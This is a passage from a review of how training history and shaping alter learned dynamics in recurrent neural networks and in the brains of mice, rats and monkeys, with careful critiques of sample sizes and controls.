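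As in the networks, a decoder of elapsed time transferred well between trial types in mice with standard shaping. In mice shaped on short-long trials alone, the decoder did much worse across trial types than within them (p = 0.009). Neural activity in the mice with standard shaping traced a loop along its first two main directions, and the first three directions accounted for more of the activity than in the mice shaped on short-long trials alone.

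The samples are small. The decoding test compared eight sessions from four mice with five sessions from four other mice, and sessions from the same mouse are not independent. For the analysis of main directions, the researchers pooled 384 neurons from different mice and randomly divided the trials into four parts. Comparing these parts can show that a result is stable, but not how much it varies between mice.

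The timing of the recordings is a bigger problem. The researchers began recording from the standard-shaping mice only after those mice had passed 70 per cent correct on the full task, but from the short-long group on its first day. The groups therefore differed in experience and performance as well as shaping. Recording from both groups on the same training days would separate early learning from the effect of the sub-task. Comparing mice with the same accuracy on each trial type would be better, although it might require training the short-long group for much longer.

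The loop in mice is also weak evidence of a limit cycle. Bowler and colleagues ran the networks for twice the length of a trial, and the activity stayed on the loop. In mice, a sequence of time cells can trace a curve along the main directions of activity without any attractor, especially after smoothing over two seconds, as in this analysis. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* reports ring-shaped activity in the same area, so cyclic dynamics there are plausible. To identify a limit cycle in the odour task, researchers would have to disturb the activity briefly and check whether it returns to the loop.

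Shaping may also teach more than a shared clock. Bigus, Bowler and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal time cell dynamics evolve with learning to reflect cognitive demands*, followed time cells in the hippocampus through the standard shaping. By the end, activity on short-long and long-short trials was similar at corresponding stages, such as the start of the second odour, even though this comes three seconds later on long-short trials. The cells therefore seemed to represent the order of events more than elapsed time. Shaping had encouraged a common representation of the two trial types, but the full task made the representations more distinct. On the first day with short-short trials, activity on different trial types separated soon after the odours began to differ.

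### Probes that the mice had never practised

The shaped networks also yielded predictions for trials outside their training. They responded to two long odours, to two medium odours of 3.5 seconds, and to a single odour of 10 seconds. An animal that licks only when two durations differ should not lick on the first two trial types, where the durations match, and would have no second odour to compare on the third.

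Bowler and colleagues tested these trials on three other mice that had mastered the task. One trial in five was a probe, and the mice never received water on probes, so they could not learn from rewards that licking was correct. Each mouse had two sessions with each kind of probe. The mice licked on all three kinds of probe, significantly more often than on short-short trials. They continued to perform well on ordinary trials.

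These results are good evidence that the mice did not simply compare the two durations. The response to two long odours was the least surprising, since earlier modelling had suggested that mice use a long odour as a signal to lick. The prediction for a single odour was riskier, because the mice had always trained with two.

However, the probes do not show that the mice use a limit cycle. In the example of drifting activity, the activity a reaches 0.63 after one long odour, 0.64 after two medium ones and 0.86 after the 10-second odour, so a network with a threshold of 0.5 would also respond to all three. The timing of the licks could distinguish the two mechanisms, because on trials with two long odours a drifting network would respond during the first odour, while the shaped networks waited until the end of the second. An experiment could test whether the different first sub-tasks led to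 these two mechanisms by giving the same probes to mice shaped only on short-long trials and comparing when each group starts to lick.

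## Structures learned on earlier tasks and reused on later ones

Shaping produced a limit cycle in the odour-timing networks before they were trained on the full task, and kindergarten training produced attractors in the waiting-time networks. This suggests that a network builds attractors and other dynamics for its early tasks, and that later training connects new inputs and outputs to them because that takes smaller changes than building new ones. A network's training history would then affect which tasks it learns quickly and which dynamics it uses to perform them.

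The one-unit memory shows how an old attractor can serve a new task. With a feedback strength of 2, the unit rests at about −1.9 or +1.9. A constant input of 0.3 moves these two states to about −1.5 and +2.3, and the unit can still store one bit. A constant input of 0.6 removes the lower state, so the unit can no longer store a bit. In a large network, a constant input that signals the current task can likewise move or remove attractors without changing the weights, so learning a new task may take little more than finding the right input.

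### Fifteen tasks in one network

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks each. The stimuli are directions on a circle, and the network usually answers with a direction. In "pro" tasks it has to respond in the direction of the stimulus, and in "anti" tasks in the opposite direction. Some tasks require an immediate response, others a response after a delay or from memory. In the rest, the network has to combine, compare or categorise stimuli. Each task has its own input line, which stays on throughout a trial to signal that the network should perform that task.

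The researchers looked for dynamical motifs, recurring pieces of network dynamics that each carry out one part of a computation. They first measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in each period of each task. The units fell into clusters, and each cluster's activity varied most in periods with similar demands, such as remembering a direction or responding from memory. Similar clusters appeared across 48 combinations of network settings, with three networks for each.

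Two periods can involve the same units without sharing an attractor, so Driscoll and colleagues also blended the inputs of the two periods:

u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

They raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps and searched for fixed points at each step. If the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and its stability did not change, they counted the motif as shared. The lower attractor in the one-unit memory would pass this test between inputs of 0 and 0.3 but not between 0 and 0.6, because it disappears before the input reaches 0.6.

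Tasks that required memory of a direction shared a ring of fixed points, with one position for each direction. In a network trained on just the pro and anti memory tasks, the ring stored the response direction, and the task input changed only where the stimulus sent the activity before it reached the ring. By contrast, the fixed points for a delayed anti response and an immediate pro response did not connect smoothly. Failing to find a smooth connection is weaker evidence than finding one, since another way of blending the inputs might have connected them.

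The sharing also occurred in noise-free networks almost ten times as large, so limited capacity does not explain it. Driscoll and colleagues also silenced individual clusters of units. Silencing the cluster for anti stimuli, for example, changed the fixed points and activity of an anti task but hardly changed those of the matching pro task. Groups of related tasks therefore depend on common units. But these networks learned all the tasks together, so the result does not show that they reused what they had learned on earlier tasks to learn later ones.

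### Learning a new task from familiar parts

To test whether networks reuse structures learned on earlier tasks, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on some tasks, then froze everything except the input for one new task. This input adds one constant to what each unit receives, so a network of 256 units has only 256 numbers to learn, compared with 65,536 connections among its units. The new task was MemoryAnti, in which the network must remember a direction and then respond in the opposite one. They trained five networks for each kind of pretraining.

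| Pretraining | Relevant experience | Learning of MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | anti responses and memory | fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | anti responses and memory | about as fast |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | memory only | much slower and variable, or failed |
| None | none | much slower, or failed |

The benefit depends on what the networks had practised, because DelayAnti and DelayPro are equally familiar kinds of task and differ only in the direction of the response. In some cases, networks pretrained on DelayPro could still learn MemoryAnti by reusing the memory ring from pretraining, but the new input had to produce a different fixed point for the anti stimulus.

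Freezing the connections makes the result easy to interpret but limits the conclusions it supports, because the old motifs could not disappear and the networks without pretraining had to rely on random connections. Driscoll and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each task in turn as the new one, and compared the results with those of networks whose connections were all trained on that task alone. Pretraining sped up early learning on nearly all tasks. But on two tasks that required matching a pair of stimuli, and shared little with the others, final performance was worse than with ordinary training. Old motifs are thus sometimes enough for a new task, but a network that can change all its connections might not keep them.

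The pretraining tasks were also mixed together, whereas shaping presents tasks in order. Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation*, point out that earlier work had shown such reuse only when networks trained on related tasks simultaneously. Their own network learns six tasks one after another, but they built reuse into its design. One system infers the current stage of the task, such as "stimulus" or "respond from memory", and assigns a probability p to each possible stage. These probabilities then weight the low-rank components of the second system's connections:

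W(t) = Σ p_z(t) W_z

When a new task contains a familiar stage z, the network can reuse the existing component W_z. The network forgot less than it did with two standard methods for reducing forgetting, and learning one task could improve performance on both later and earlier ones. This shows that a network can usefully reuse components when it learns tasks in sequence, but an ordinary network has no system that labels the stages for it.

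According to The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, Driscoll calls the reuse of motifs during curriculum learning "the big hypothesis". If this hypothesis is correct, the order in which an animal learns tasks should affect its strategy as well as its speed. Driscoll planned to test both effects in mice.

### Rats that learn one odour problem after another

In *Evolving schema representations in orbitofrontal ensembles during learning*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained nine rats on a series of problems with the same underlying structure. On each trial, a rat smelled one of 16 odours and decided whether to go to a well for sugar water. The odours came in four sequences of six, and only some of them brought a reward.

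| Position | S1a | S1b | S2a | S2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0+ | 2+ | 8+ | 10+ |
| Second | 1− | 3− | 9− | 11− |
| Third | 4− | 4− | 12− | 12− |
| Fourth | 5+ | 5+ | 13+ | 13− |
| Fifth | 6− | 6− | 14− | 14+ |
| Sixth | 7+ | 7+ | 15+ | 15+ |

Most odours always have the same meaning, so a rat could learn them one by one. Odours 13 and 14 are the exceptions. To respond correctly to odour 13, the rat must remember whether the sequence began with odours 8 and 9 or with 10 and 11, although odour 12 comes in between in both cases.

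After shaping on one set of odours, the rats learned five new problems, spending 15 to 23 days on each. Every problem had 16 new odours in the same arrangement. Rats start a trial sooner when they expect more reward in the next few trials, so their delays indicate how well they know the sequences. Zhou and colleagues compared the delays early on the first day of a problem with those at the end of training. The correlation was 0.17 on the first problem and 0.77 on the fifth. The rats had learned something about the arrangement that did not depend on particular odours, a kind of general knowledge that psychologists call a schema.

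Zhou and colleagues recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex throughout, and pooled about 1,100 neurons from all rats and problems for each day of training. As the rats learned, a few dimensions accounted for a growing share of the activity, and this compression happened sooner on later problems. The activity became more similar for odours near the start of the sequences that called for the same response, and more different for odours 13 and 14 when their meaning changed.

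Zhou and colleagues then aligned the activity from different problems and trained a decoder to identify the 24 combinations of sequence and position. The decoder also worked on problems and rats that it had not been trained on. It did much worse when the researchers scrambled the order of the combinations separately in each problem before aligning the activity. The brain activity therefore reflected the structure that the problems had in common. But the researchers describe their neural evidence as correlative, and they had no unshaped group for comparison because all nine rats had gone through shaping.

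### Single attractors that become sequences

In *Shaping Sequence Attractor Schema in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chu, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same task in three stages. In the first stage, the network receives one odour at a time and learns to report its identity and whether it brings a reward. In the second, the same 16 odours arrive in the four sequences, and the network has to report only the reward. In the third, it learns five new problems, each with 16 new odours. Every odour has its own input line, so for each new problem the network must connect 16 new inputs to what it has already learned.

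The rats started with one pair of odours from S1 and gradually learned the others, then practised odours 13 and 14 alone while the researchers repeatedly swapped which of the two brought a reward. The networks model the general progression from parts to whole, but not the rats' exact training history.

Like the rats, the networks learned new problems in fewer and fewer trials. Chu and colleagues compared the geometry of the networks' activity with that of the rats' by measuring the distance between the activity patterns for each pair of the 24 combinations, then correlating each network's distances with the rats'. The correlation was above 0.9 for shaped networks and markedly lower for networks trained directly on a set of sequence problems.

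After the single-odour stage, a search for fixed points found 16 separate attractors, one for each odour. During training on the sequences, these attractors moved and formed four paths with six attractors each. At the attractor examined most closely, disturbances died away most slowly in the direction of the next step in the sequence, so a new odour could easily push the activity that way.

On later problems, the paths for S1a, S1b and S2a converged into one, probably because all three have the same reward pattern, + − − + − +, while S2b has + − − − + +. Predicting only rewards does not require a network to distinguish the first three. The network can then link new odours to the common path, and Chu and colleagues report that a perturbation experiment supported this path's role as a reusable template.

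Networks trained first on single odours reached the criterion on the sequences in fewer trials than networks without this stage, even when the count included the single-odour trials. This comparison used five seeds. Networks also learned to recognise spoken keywords faster when their training progressed similarly, from speech sounds to whole words.

The comparison with rat brains is harder to interpret. When Chu and colleagues introduce the unshaped control, they do not say whether it had the same total training as the shaped networks or had reached the same accuracy. The shaped networks had also practised identifying odours, which the sequence task does not require, and this extra objective could explain some of the difference in geometry.

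A network's accuracy affects how strongly its table of distances correlates with the rats'. Half of the 24 combinations bring a reward, so 144 of the 276 possible pairs consist of one rewarded and one unrewarded combination. Any network that predicts rewards well has to separate these pairs, and this alone makes its table somewhat similar to the rats'. A network that predicts rewards poorly would have a lower correlation even if it were on the way to the same solution.

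The timing of the comparison may matter too. Chu and colleagues report that in unshaped networks the paths for S2a and S2b first collapsed into one and later separated, while shaped networks followed a different course. This suggests that unshaped networks can correct at least this early mistake. Comparing shaped and unshaped networks at equal accuracy on odours 13 and 14 would show whether any difference remains after that.

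### Blocking reuse to test whether it speeds learning

Networks can also get faster at learning successive problems without first training on an easier one. In *Schema formation in a neural population subspace underlies learning-to-learn*, Goudar, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2023) trained networks to link each of two stimuli to one of two responses. The stimulus lasts half a second, and the network has to wait another second before responding. Once it reaches the required accuracy, it moves on to a problem with two new stimuli.

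The first problem took a few thousand trials and the second a few hundred. After several hundred problems, the networks needed only about 20, as experienced monkeys do on similar tasks. Averaged over 30 networks, the fitted curve is roughly

trials on problem p ≈ 21 + C e^(−p/48)

where C sets the initial height of the curve. After 100 problems, the excess over 21 trials has fallen by almost 90 per cent. This gradual improvement is called learning to learn. Because it occurs without a single-stimulus stage, the similar speedup in Chu and colleagues' networks may come from repeated practice with the same problem structure, whatever the first stage contributes.

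Goudar and colleagues found that activity on the first 50 problems shared a subspace of only two or three dimensions, which contained about 89 per cent of the variation in activity. The shared activity represented the timing of the trial and the chosen response. Differences between stimuli took up about eight other dimensions but accounted for little of the variation.

To test whether sharing this subspace caused the faster learning, they trained networks on one problem and then changed the output weights so that activity in the old decision subspace no longer affected the response. They froze these weights and trained the networks on a second problem, which the networks learned as slowly as the first. Learning remained fast when they froze the output weights without changing them, or when they instead changed how stimulus-related activity affected the outputs.

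This is the strongest evidence here that reuse speeds learning. All the networks had practised a first problem, and the researchers counted the trials each needed to reach the same accuracy on the second, so neither earlier practice nor a difference in final accuracy explains the result. But the intervention removes more than an abstract schema, because the old activity also controls basic behaviour, such as waiting for the response period, which a network has to learn on its first problem. Some of the extra trials could have been spent relearning this behaviour.

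Goudar and colleagues also asked what the remaining learning consists of. Let F be the movement of the activity at each state before learning, and ΔF the change in this movement due to new weights. If r is the state after learning and r′ the state at the same moment before learning, the difference between them changes at each step by

F(r) − F(r′) + ΔF(r)

In this sum, the movement of the activity towards the new solution came mainly from F, the old dynamics. The new weights mostly protected the old structure by cancelling sideways movements that the new stimuli caused. As the networks learned more problems, their accumulated weight changes made the shared activity less sensitive to new stimuli, so later problems needed smaller corrections.

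These results explain a difference in speed between experienced and inexperienced networks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* likewise studies the effect of pretrained networks' additional experience and does not match total training. This design is reasonable for studying how experience accumulates, but it cannot show whether one order of training is better than another of the same length.

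### Signs of reuse in animal brains

*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* reports that when monkeys switched between three related tasks, their brains represented stimulus features and movements in subspaces shared across tasks. As in the networks of Driscoll and colleagues, this shared activity is consistent with reuse, but it does not show whether the brain built the structure for one task and later applied it to another.

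Recordings during learning can address this more directly. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, followed four rats that foraged among three patches, each with two reward ports. The rats first learned which ports were most likely to give a reward. Under a new rule, repeated visits to a patch made rewards there less likely until the rat went elsewhere.

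In the medial prefrontal cortex, activity moved along a spiral as a rat came closer to leaving a patch. The spiral was already present in early sessions under the new rule. As the rats learned the rule, the activity began to reset on the way to the next patch, before they found out whether it held a reward. Learning seems to have reshaped existing dynamics, but the analysis covers only sessions under the new rule, so the spiral could have formed during the first of them rather than in earlier training.

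*Hippocampal output suppresses orbitofrontal cortex schema cell formation* silenced the ventral subiculum, an output area of the hippocampus, while rats learned new problems. By the third day, more neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded in the same way across problems than in control rats. The share of reused responses therefore depends on other brain areas as well as on training. A test like that of Goudar and colleagues would have to block these shared responses themselves and measure how long the next problem takes to learn.

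### When the old structure does not fit

A learned structure that makes similar problems easier can lead to errors when the rule changes. The brain has to keep what it knows and still be able to learn something different, which *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain* calls the stability–plasticity dilemma.

Maor, Atwell and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning*, trained five rats on two conflicting rules. The rats first learned to respond to an odour only if it differed from the previous one. They then had to ignore this rule and respond to four of eight odours, whatever came before. Four control rats learned only the second rule.

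The five rats kept making errors that fitted the old rule, a pattern absent in the controls. Even so, overall accuracy on the new rule did not differ significantly between the groups, although a modest difference could easily go undetected with nine rats.

The orbitofrontal cortex also continued to represent the old rule after the rats had stopped following it. In the five rats, a decoder could detect from this activity whether an odour differed from the previous one, even for odours it had not been trained on. Its accuracy was 61 to 82 per cent across sessions, compared with 53 to 57 per cent in controls and 50 per cent by chance. The directions of activity for the two rules became almost perpendicular, which would let a downstream brain area read the new rule with little interference from the old one.

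Once the rats had begun to tell the rules apart, those with a clearer representation of the old rule surprisingly followed it less and did better on the new one. Separate representations may explain this correlation by making it easier for a rat to set the old rule aside. Attention could be a simpler explanation, since an attentive rat might both perform better and have activity that is easier to decode.

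Maor and colleagues therefore temporarily inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex in other rats while they learned the first rule. These rats were later worse at learning the second rule. Activity in this area during early learning thus affects later learning, even when the rules conflict. The benefit may not come from the stored rule itself, because the inactivation could also have disrupted other things the rats learned at the time, such as which features of the task to attend to. Inactivating only the neurons that still represent the old rule, after the switch to the new one, would help distinguish between these explanations.

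## Animals that perform the same task after different training

The mice that Bowler and colleagues shaped on short-long trials alone performed worse than the others, so differences in their neural activity could reflect lower accuracy as well as different training. In other experiments, animals with different training performed a common task about equally well but differed in which brain areas they needed or in how their neurons responded. Showing that training caused these differences is harder, because animals with the same training can also solve a task in different ways.

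### Silencing the cortex in mice with different experience

Arlt, Barroso-Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, trained mice to run through a virtual Y-shaped maze. Each mouse ran on a ball with its head fixed while a screen showed the maze moving past. Horizontal bars on the walls meant the reward was in the left arm, and vertical bars meant it was in the right. In the simple task, the bars were visible throughout the run and their meaning never changed.

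One group of mice trained only on this task. A second group learned it and then a delay task, in which the bars covered only the first part of the maze and the mice had to run for about four more seconds without them. A third group learned a switching task, in which the meaning of the bars reversed two or three times per session without any signal. The second and third groups then spent 14 daily sessions on the simple task, which was the same as the switching task under one of its two rules.

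The researchers used mice whose inhibitory neurons respond to light, so shining light on part of the cortex silences it. They targeted the posterior parietal cortex, which is thought to turn visual information into plans for movement, and the retrosplenial cortex, which supports navigation and spatial memory. On control trials they aimed the light outside the brain. The table shows accuracy on the simple task, where chance is 50 per cent.

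| Harder training beforehand | Mice | Parietal cortex silenced | Retrosplenial cortex silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 90% | 77% |
| Delay task | 5 | 67% | 62% |
| Switching task | 5 | 67% | 61% |

The three groups performed similarly on control trials, partly because each block of light trials began only after a mouse had been correct on at least 85 per cent of the previous 30 trials. But the mice with harder training also did well in their first session after the change, so they were not struggling with an unfamiliar task.

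After delay training, the larger effect of silencing lasted the full two weeks in both the parietal and retrosplenial cortex. After switching training, it lasted two weeks in the parietal cortex but was greatest in the first week in the retrosplenial cortex. Going back to the first task undid the effects of the second in Ger and Barak's linear network, but two weeks back on the simple task did not undo the effects of delay or switching training in the mice.

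The effect disappeared on an even simpler task, in which a checkerboard marked the correct arm and the mouse only had to run towards it. Silencing either area lowered accuracy only slightly on this task, whatever the mice had learned before. Harder training therefore seems to have made the mice more dependent on these areas for choices based on the learned meaning of the bars. It did not make them more sensitive to the light in general, or unable to run a maze without these areas.

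The effect of silencing was also not limited to the extra demands of the harder tasks. While mice were still performing the delay task, silencing either area impaired them both during the delay and in the first part of the maze, when the bars were visible. In the switching task, silencing the parietal cortex between trials did not slow the mice's adjustment to a new rule.

### Changes in activity as well as necessity

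Arlt and colleagues also recorded hundreds of neurons at a time during the simple task, in three mice without harder training and two that had learned the switching task. They measured how well each neuron distinguished trials with horizontal bars from trials with vertical bars:

selectivity = 2 |P − ½|

Here P is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random trial of one type than on a random trial of the other. Selectivity is 0 if the neuron is equally active on both types (P = ½) and 1 if it is always more active on one type.

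In the parietal and retrosplenial cortex, neurons were more active and more selective in the mice with switching experience, and a decoder identified the trial type more accurately. In the primary visual cortex, activity and selectivity were similar in both groups, as expected if both groups saw the same images. In all three areas, pairs of neurons shared fewer random fluctuations after switching training. Shared fluctuations can limit what a population encodes because averaging over neurons does not remove them, but artificially removing them improved decoding only slightly.

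Mice with different training differed in both their task representations and how much they needed each brain area. The change in activity alone probably does not explain the change in need. In mice without harder training, both areas already contained a good deal of information about the trial type, yet those mice barely needed the parietal cortex. Harder training may have led other brain areas to rely more on signals that were already present.

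Arlt and colleagues suggest that the harder tasks create a network of brain areas for linking bars to choices, and that mice keep using it when the task becomes easier. An advantage of keeping it is that mice from the switching group, after two weeks on the simple task, could still return within one session to the rule they had not been using. This resembles the reuse of old dynamics in artificial networks, although whether the mice kept the same attractors cannot be determined from silencing and average selectivity.

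### How strong the evidence from the mice is

Both comparisons use the same four mice that had no harder training. If those four happened to depend unusually little on the parietal cortex, both comparisons would be misleading. The reported p values, many below 0.001, don't fully account for this risk because they come from resampling sessions pooled across mice, which treats the four mice's 45 sessions much like 45 separate observations.

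A more cautious test would use one number per mouse. The nine mice can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways. If silencing impaired every mouse in one group more than every mouse in the other, the two-sided p value would be 2/126, or 0.016, which is still fairly good evidence. The recordings compare three mice with two, so the lowest possible p value is 2/10, or 0.2, and they cannot establish a difference between the groups by this standard.

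The researchers did not assign mice to groups at random, and they trained littermates that shared a cage on the same sequence of tasks. Differences between litters could therefore look like effects of training. The experimenters also knew which group each mouse belonged to. Gradual changes in the equipment are less likely to explain the difference between groups, because the researchers collected the data from the simple-only mice between two batches of switching-task mice, and silencing had similar effects in both batches.

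The amount of training is harder to rule out. Mice learned the simple task faster than the harder ones, so the simple-only group had less training before silencing began. Perhaps long practice of any kind makes these areas necessary. But Arlt and colleagues point out that the effects of silencing in the simple-only mice stayed stable over a long period. A more direct check would be to train another group on the simple task for as long as the others spent on all their tasks.

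Two mice tested on both tasks provide some within-animal evidence. Before delay training, silencing the parietal cortex lowered their accuracy on the simple task by 5 percentage points, and silencing the retrosplenial cortex lowered it by 16. Later, on the delay task, the drops were 37 and 36 points. The drops may have grown because the mice had changed or because the delay task depends more on these areas. Repeating the silencing on the simple task after delay training would help distinguish these explanations.

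### A visual area that training can make more or less important

Experiments on monkeys had already shown that training can change whether a brain area is needed for a task. The experiments studied the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex closely linked to seeing motion. According to McGill University, people with damage to this area can see stationary objects clearly but cannot see movement.

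Many neurons in MT also respond to depth. Wallisch and Movshon (2008), in *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex*, discuss an experiment in which Chowdhury and DeAngelis trained monkeys on two depth tasks. In the coarse task, the monkeys judged whether a surface made of dots, shown among many other dots that served as noise, was nearer or farther than the point they were looking at. In the fine task, they judged whether a disc was slightly in front of or behind a surrounding ring.

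When the monkeys had learned only the coarse task, a drug that inactivates MT impaired their performance. After the same monkeys learned the fine task, the drug impaired neither fine nor coarse judgements, although the responses of MT neurons had not changed. Chowdhury and DeAngelis concluded that because MT signals were unreliable for fine depth, the brain areas that make the decision switched to a better source of information during fine training and kept using it for the coarse task.

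Liu and Pack (2017), in *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, found a change in the opposite direction. Inactivating MT had little effect on how well monkeys judged motion after they had trained on moving stripes, but after they had trained on moving dots, it impaired their judgements of both dots and stripes.

So the same area can become less important after one kind of training and more important after another. Possibly the brain settles on the signals that worked for the more demanding task and then uses them for the easier one. This would also fit the mouse results if the parietal and retrosplenial cortex are especially useful for handling delays and changing rules. Wallisch and Movshon add that the monkeys in the depth experiment had learned to judge motion before or while they learned to judge depth, which may be why they used MT for depth at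 all. If they had started with a texture task, they might never have relied on MT.

Testing the same monkeys before and after new training removes stable differences between individuals, an advantage over comparing four mice with five others. But a change over time can have causes other than the new task. Arlt and colleagues cite studies in which the cortex was essential while animals learned a movement but no longer needed once they had mastered it. To rule this out for depth, an experiment would also need monkeys that continued with only the coarse task for the same length of time.

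### Four monkeys that sort directions of motion

*Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history* (Latimer and Freedman, 2023) compares neural activity in monkeys that learned the same task after different training. A monkey saw a field of moving dots and, after a delay, a second field. An arbitrary boundary divided all directions of motion into two equal categories. The monkey had to release a bar if both directions were in the same category, even if they were almost opposite, and hold it if they were in different categories, even if they were close together.

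Two monkeys trained only on this categorisation task. The other two first trained extensively on a discrimination task with the same stimuli and timing, in which directions counted as a match only if they were identical. They then spent months learning to categorise. In the final recordings, all four monkeys had a median session accuracy of at least 90 per cent.

The recordings come from the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements, attention and visual decisions. A neuron there may encode the category, the direction, or a mixture of both. A purely category-selective neuron responds in one way to every direction on one side of the boundary and in another way to every direction on the other side. A neuron with cosine tuning instead changes its response gradually with the direction θ:

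response = b + a cos(θ − θ₀)

where b is the average response, a the strength of the tuning and θ₀ the direction the neuron prefers. The boundary ran from 45 to 225 degrees. Take a neuron that prefers 135 degrees, in the middle of one category. Its responses to 35 and 55 degrees, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary, differ by only 17 per cent of its full range. A category-selective neuron would use its full range to separate them.

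Cosine tuning was stronger in the monkeys pretrained on discrimination, while average category selectivity was stronger in the pair trained only on categorization. When the second stimulus appeared, the category of the first was also easier to decode from the activity of the category-only pair, whatever the second stimulus's direction. The two groups also differed in their errors, with the pretrained monkeys making more when the two directions were similar. This suggests that they relied more on comparing the directions themselves.

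These differences are consistent with one another and make sense given the earlier task, but four animals are too few to show that the earlier task caused them. If training had no effect and the monkeys simply differed from one another, the pretrained pair would still have either the two highest or the two lowest values on any one measure one time in three, because there are six ways to choose two monkeys from four. With three unrelated measures, the chance that at least one would separate the pairs in this way is about 70 per cent.

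Recording more neurons does not make up for having only two monkeys in each group. The average difference in category selectivity was 0.051 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.044 to 0.059. The interval is narrow because the data include about 60 neurons from one pair of monkeys and 250 from the other. Monkeys with the same training history also differed. For example, one of the two pretrained monkeys showed significant category tuning during the delay but not while the first stimulus was visible.

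The last stage of training also differed between the two pairs. When the pretrained monkeys' performance levelled off, the researchers gave them extra practice that concentrated on directions near the category boundary, which could itself have encouraged fine comparisons between directions. Recordings from before this practice exist, but the monkeys were less accurate then, so using them would replace one difference between the pairs with another. Latimer and Freedman therefore conclude that the activity may reflect training history, a particular strategy, or both.

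### Rats with the same training and different mechanisms

Variation among animals given the same training therefore matters as much in these experiments as variation between seeds does in networks. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, studied this variation in rats trained by an automated procedure. The rats heard 1.3 seconds of rapid clicks, each from the left or right and either high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials, they had to report which side had produced more clicks, and in others whether more clicks had been high or low, so the same sounds could require opposite responses.

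To solve the task, the brain has to give a click's location more influence on the choice when location matters than when pitch matters. If the list of numbers i describes how a click initially changes neural activity, and s describes how strongly the later dynamics carry each part of that change into the decision, the final effect of the click is s·i. The difference in effect between the relevant and the irrelevant context is then exactly

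s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

where a bar means the average over the two contexts and Δ the difference between them. The first term comes from a change in the input, and the second from a change in the dynamics that process it.

The change in the input can act directly along the direction of activity that represents the decision, so that relevant and irrelevant clicks immediately affect activity along that direction differently. It can also act along other directions and influence the decision only later. A change in the dynamics also takes time to have an effect. A brain can mix these three mechanisms in any proportion.

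How quickly a rat's brain separates relevant from irrelevant clicks should affect the rat's behaviour. If the separation is immediate, context should matter as much for clicks late in the sound as for early ones. If it is slow, the brain cannot finish it for the last clicks before the choice, so context should matter less for them.

All the rats performed well, but they differed widely on both the neural and behavioural measures. In seven rats with recordings, those whose neurons showed a slower separation also showed a greater loss of context effects for late clicks (r = −0.73). Pagan and colleagues took the neural measure from clicks in the first half of the sound and the behavioural measure from clicks in the second half, so chance effects of the same clicks could not have produced the correlation. A single rat could use different mixtures for location and pitch. The method cannot yet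 distinguish a change in the dynamics from an indirect change in the input, because both are slow.

The networks that the researchers trained on the task mostly used changes in the dynamics. When the researchers built networks with other mixtures of mechanisms, the usual plots of average activity looked much the same for all of them and resembled the recordings from rats. Two groups of animals could therefore use different mechanisms even if these plots looked the same. Finding different mechanisms in a few animals with different training would also be weak evidence that training caused the difference, since animals with the same training differ too.

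### Early habits that predict later strategies

Animals trained with the same protocol still have different experiences. The rats took between two and five months to learn the click task, and chance determines which stimuli and rewards an animal encounters early in training. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that such early differences can affect an animal's strategy weeks later.

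Forty mice were trained without shaping, on a task that stayed the same from the first day to the last. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. On some trials there was no pattern, and either choice earned water half the time. Thirty of the mice reached at least 70 per cent accuracy, after a median of 19 days.

At first the mice ignored the patterns, and many developed a preference for one side. Later, some used the patterns on both sides. Others used only the patterns on one side and made the opposite choice whenever they saw none there. Both strategies work because each trial with a pattern shows it on only one side, and the mice reached similar accuracy with either.

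The mice's early preference predicted their later strategy. They tended to learn about the pattern on the side they had first favoured. Comparisons of behavioural models suggest that the early preference came both from chance differences in how often each choice had been rewarded and from an initial preference, such as handedness, that differed between individuals.

The strategies also affected what the mice learned next. Liebana and colleagues stimulated the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, in one part of the striatum after wrong choices. In mice with a one-sided strategy, this changed later choices only on trials with the pattern they used. Extra water after wrong choices also changed choices on the other trials. Mice with equal accuracy but different strategies may therefore learn different things from the same dopamine signal.

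### Why a small early bias can last

To explain the paths, Liebana and colleagues built a small network with two layers of weights. Its inputs are the left pattern, the right pattern and a constant signal for everything that stays the same from trial to trial. Its outputs are the expected rewards for choosing left and right. Each input's contribution is a product of weights, so this network learns much like the two-weight network, where each weight changes in proportion to the other.

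In that network, two weights of zero never change, although the answer is wrong. If both start at the same small positive value w and the target is 1, they grow at first roughly as

w e^(2τ)

Learning therefore starts very slowly and then speeds up. The zero point is a saddle, as in the flip-flop networks, but here the weights linger near it during training, rather than the activity during a trial.

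The model of the mice has a series of such saddles. If chance rewards make it favour the right, it chooses right on most trials and is often rewarded for doing so when the pattern is on the right. As it learns to associate the right-hand pattern with choosing right, its general preference for the right weakens, and it begins to choose left when that pattern is missing. It now chooses correctly on most trials without using the left-hand pattern, and stays near another saddle for a while. A model with an early preference for the left goes through the same stages with the sides reversed, and one with little preference learns about both patterns at the same time.

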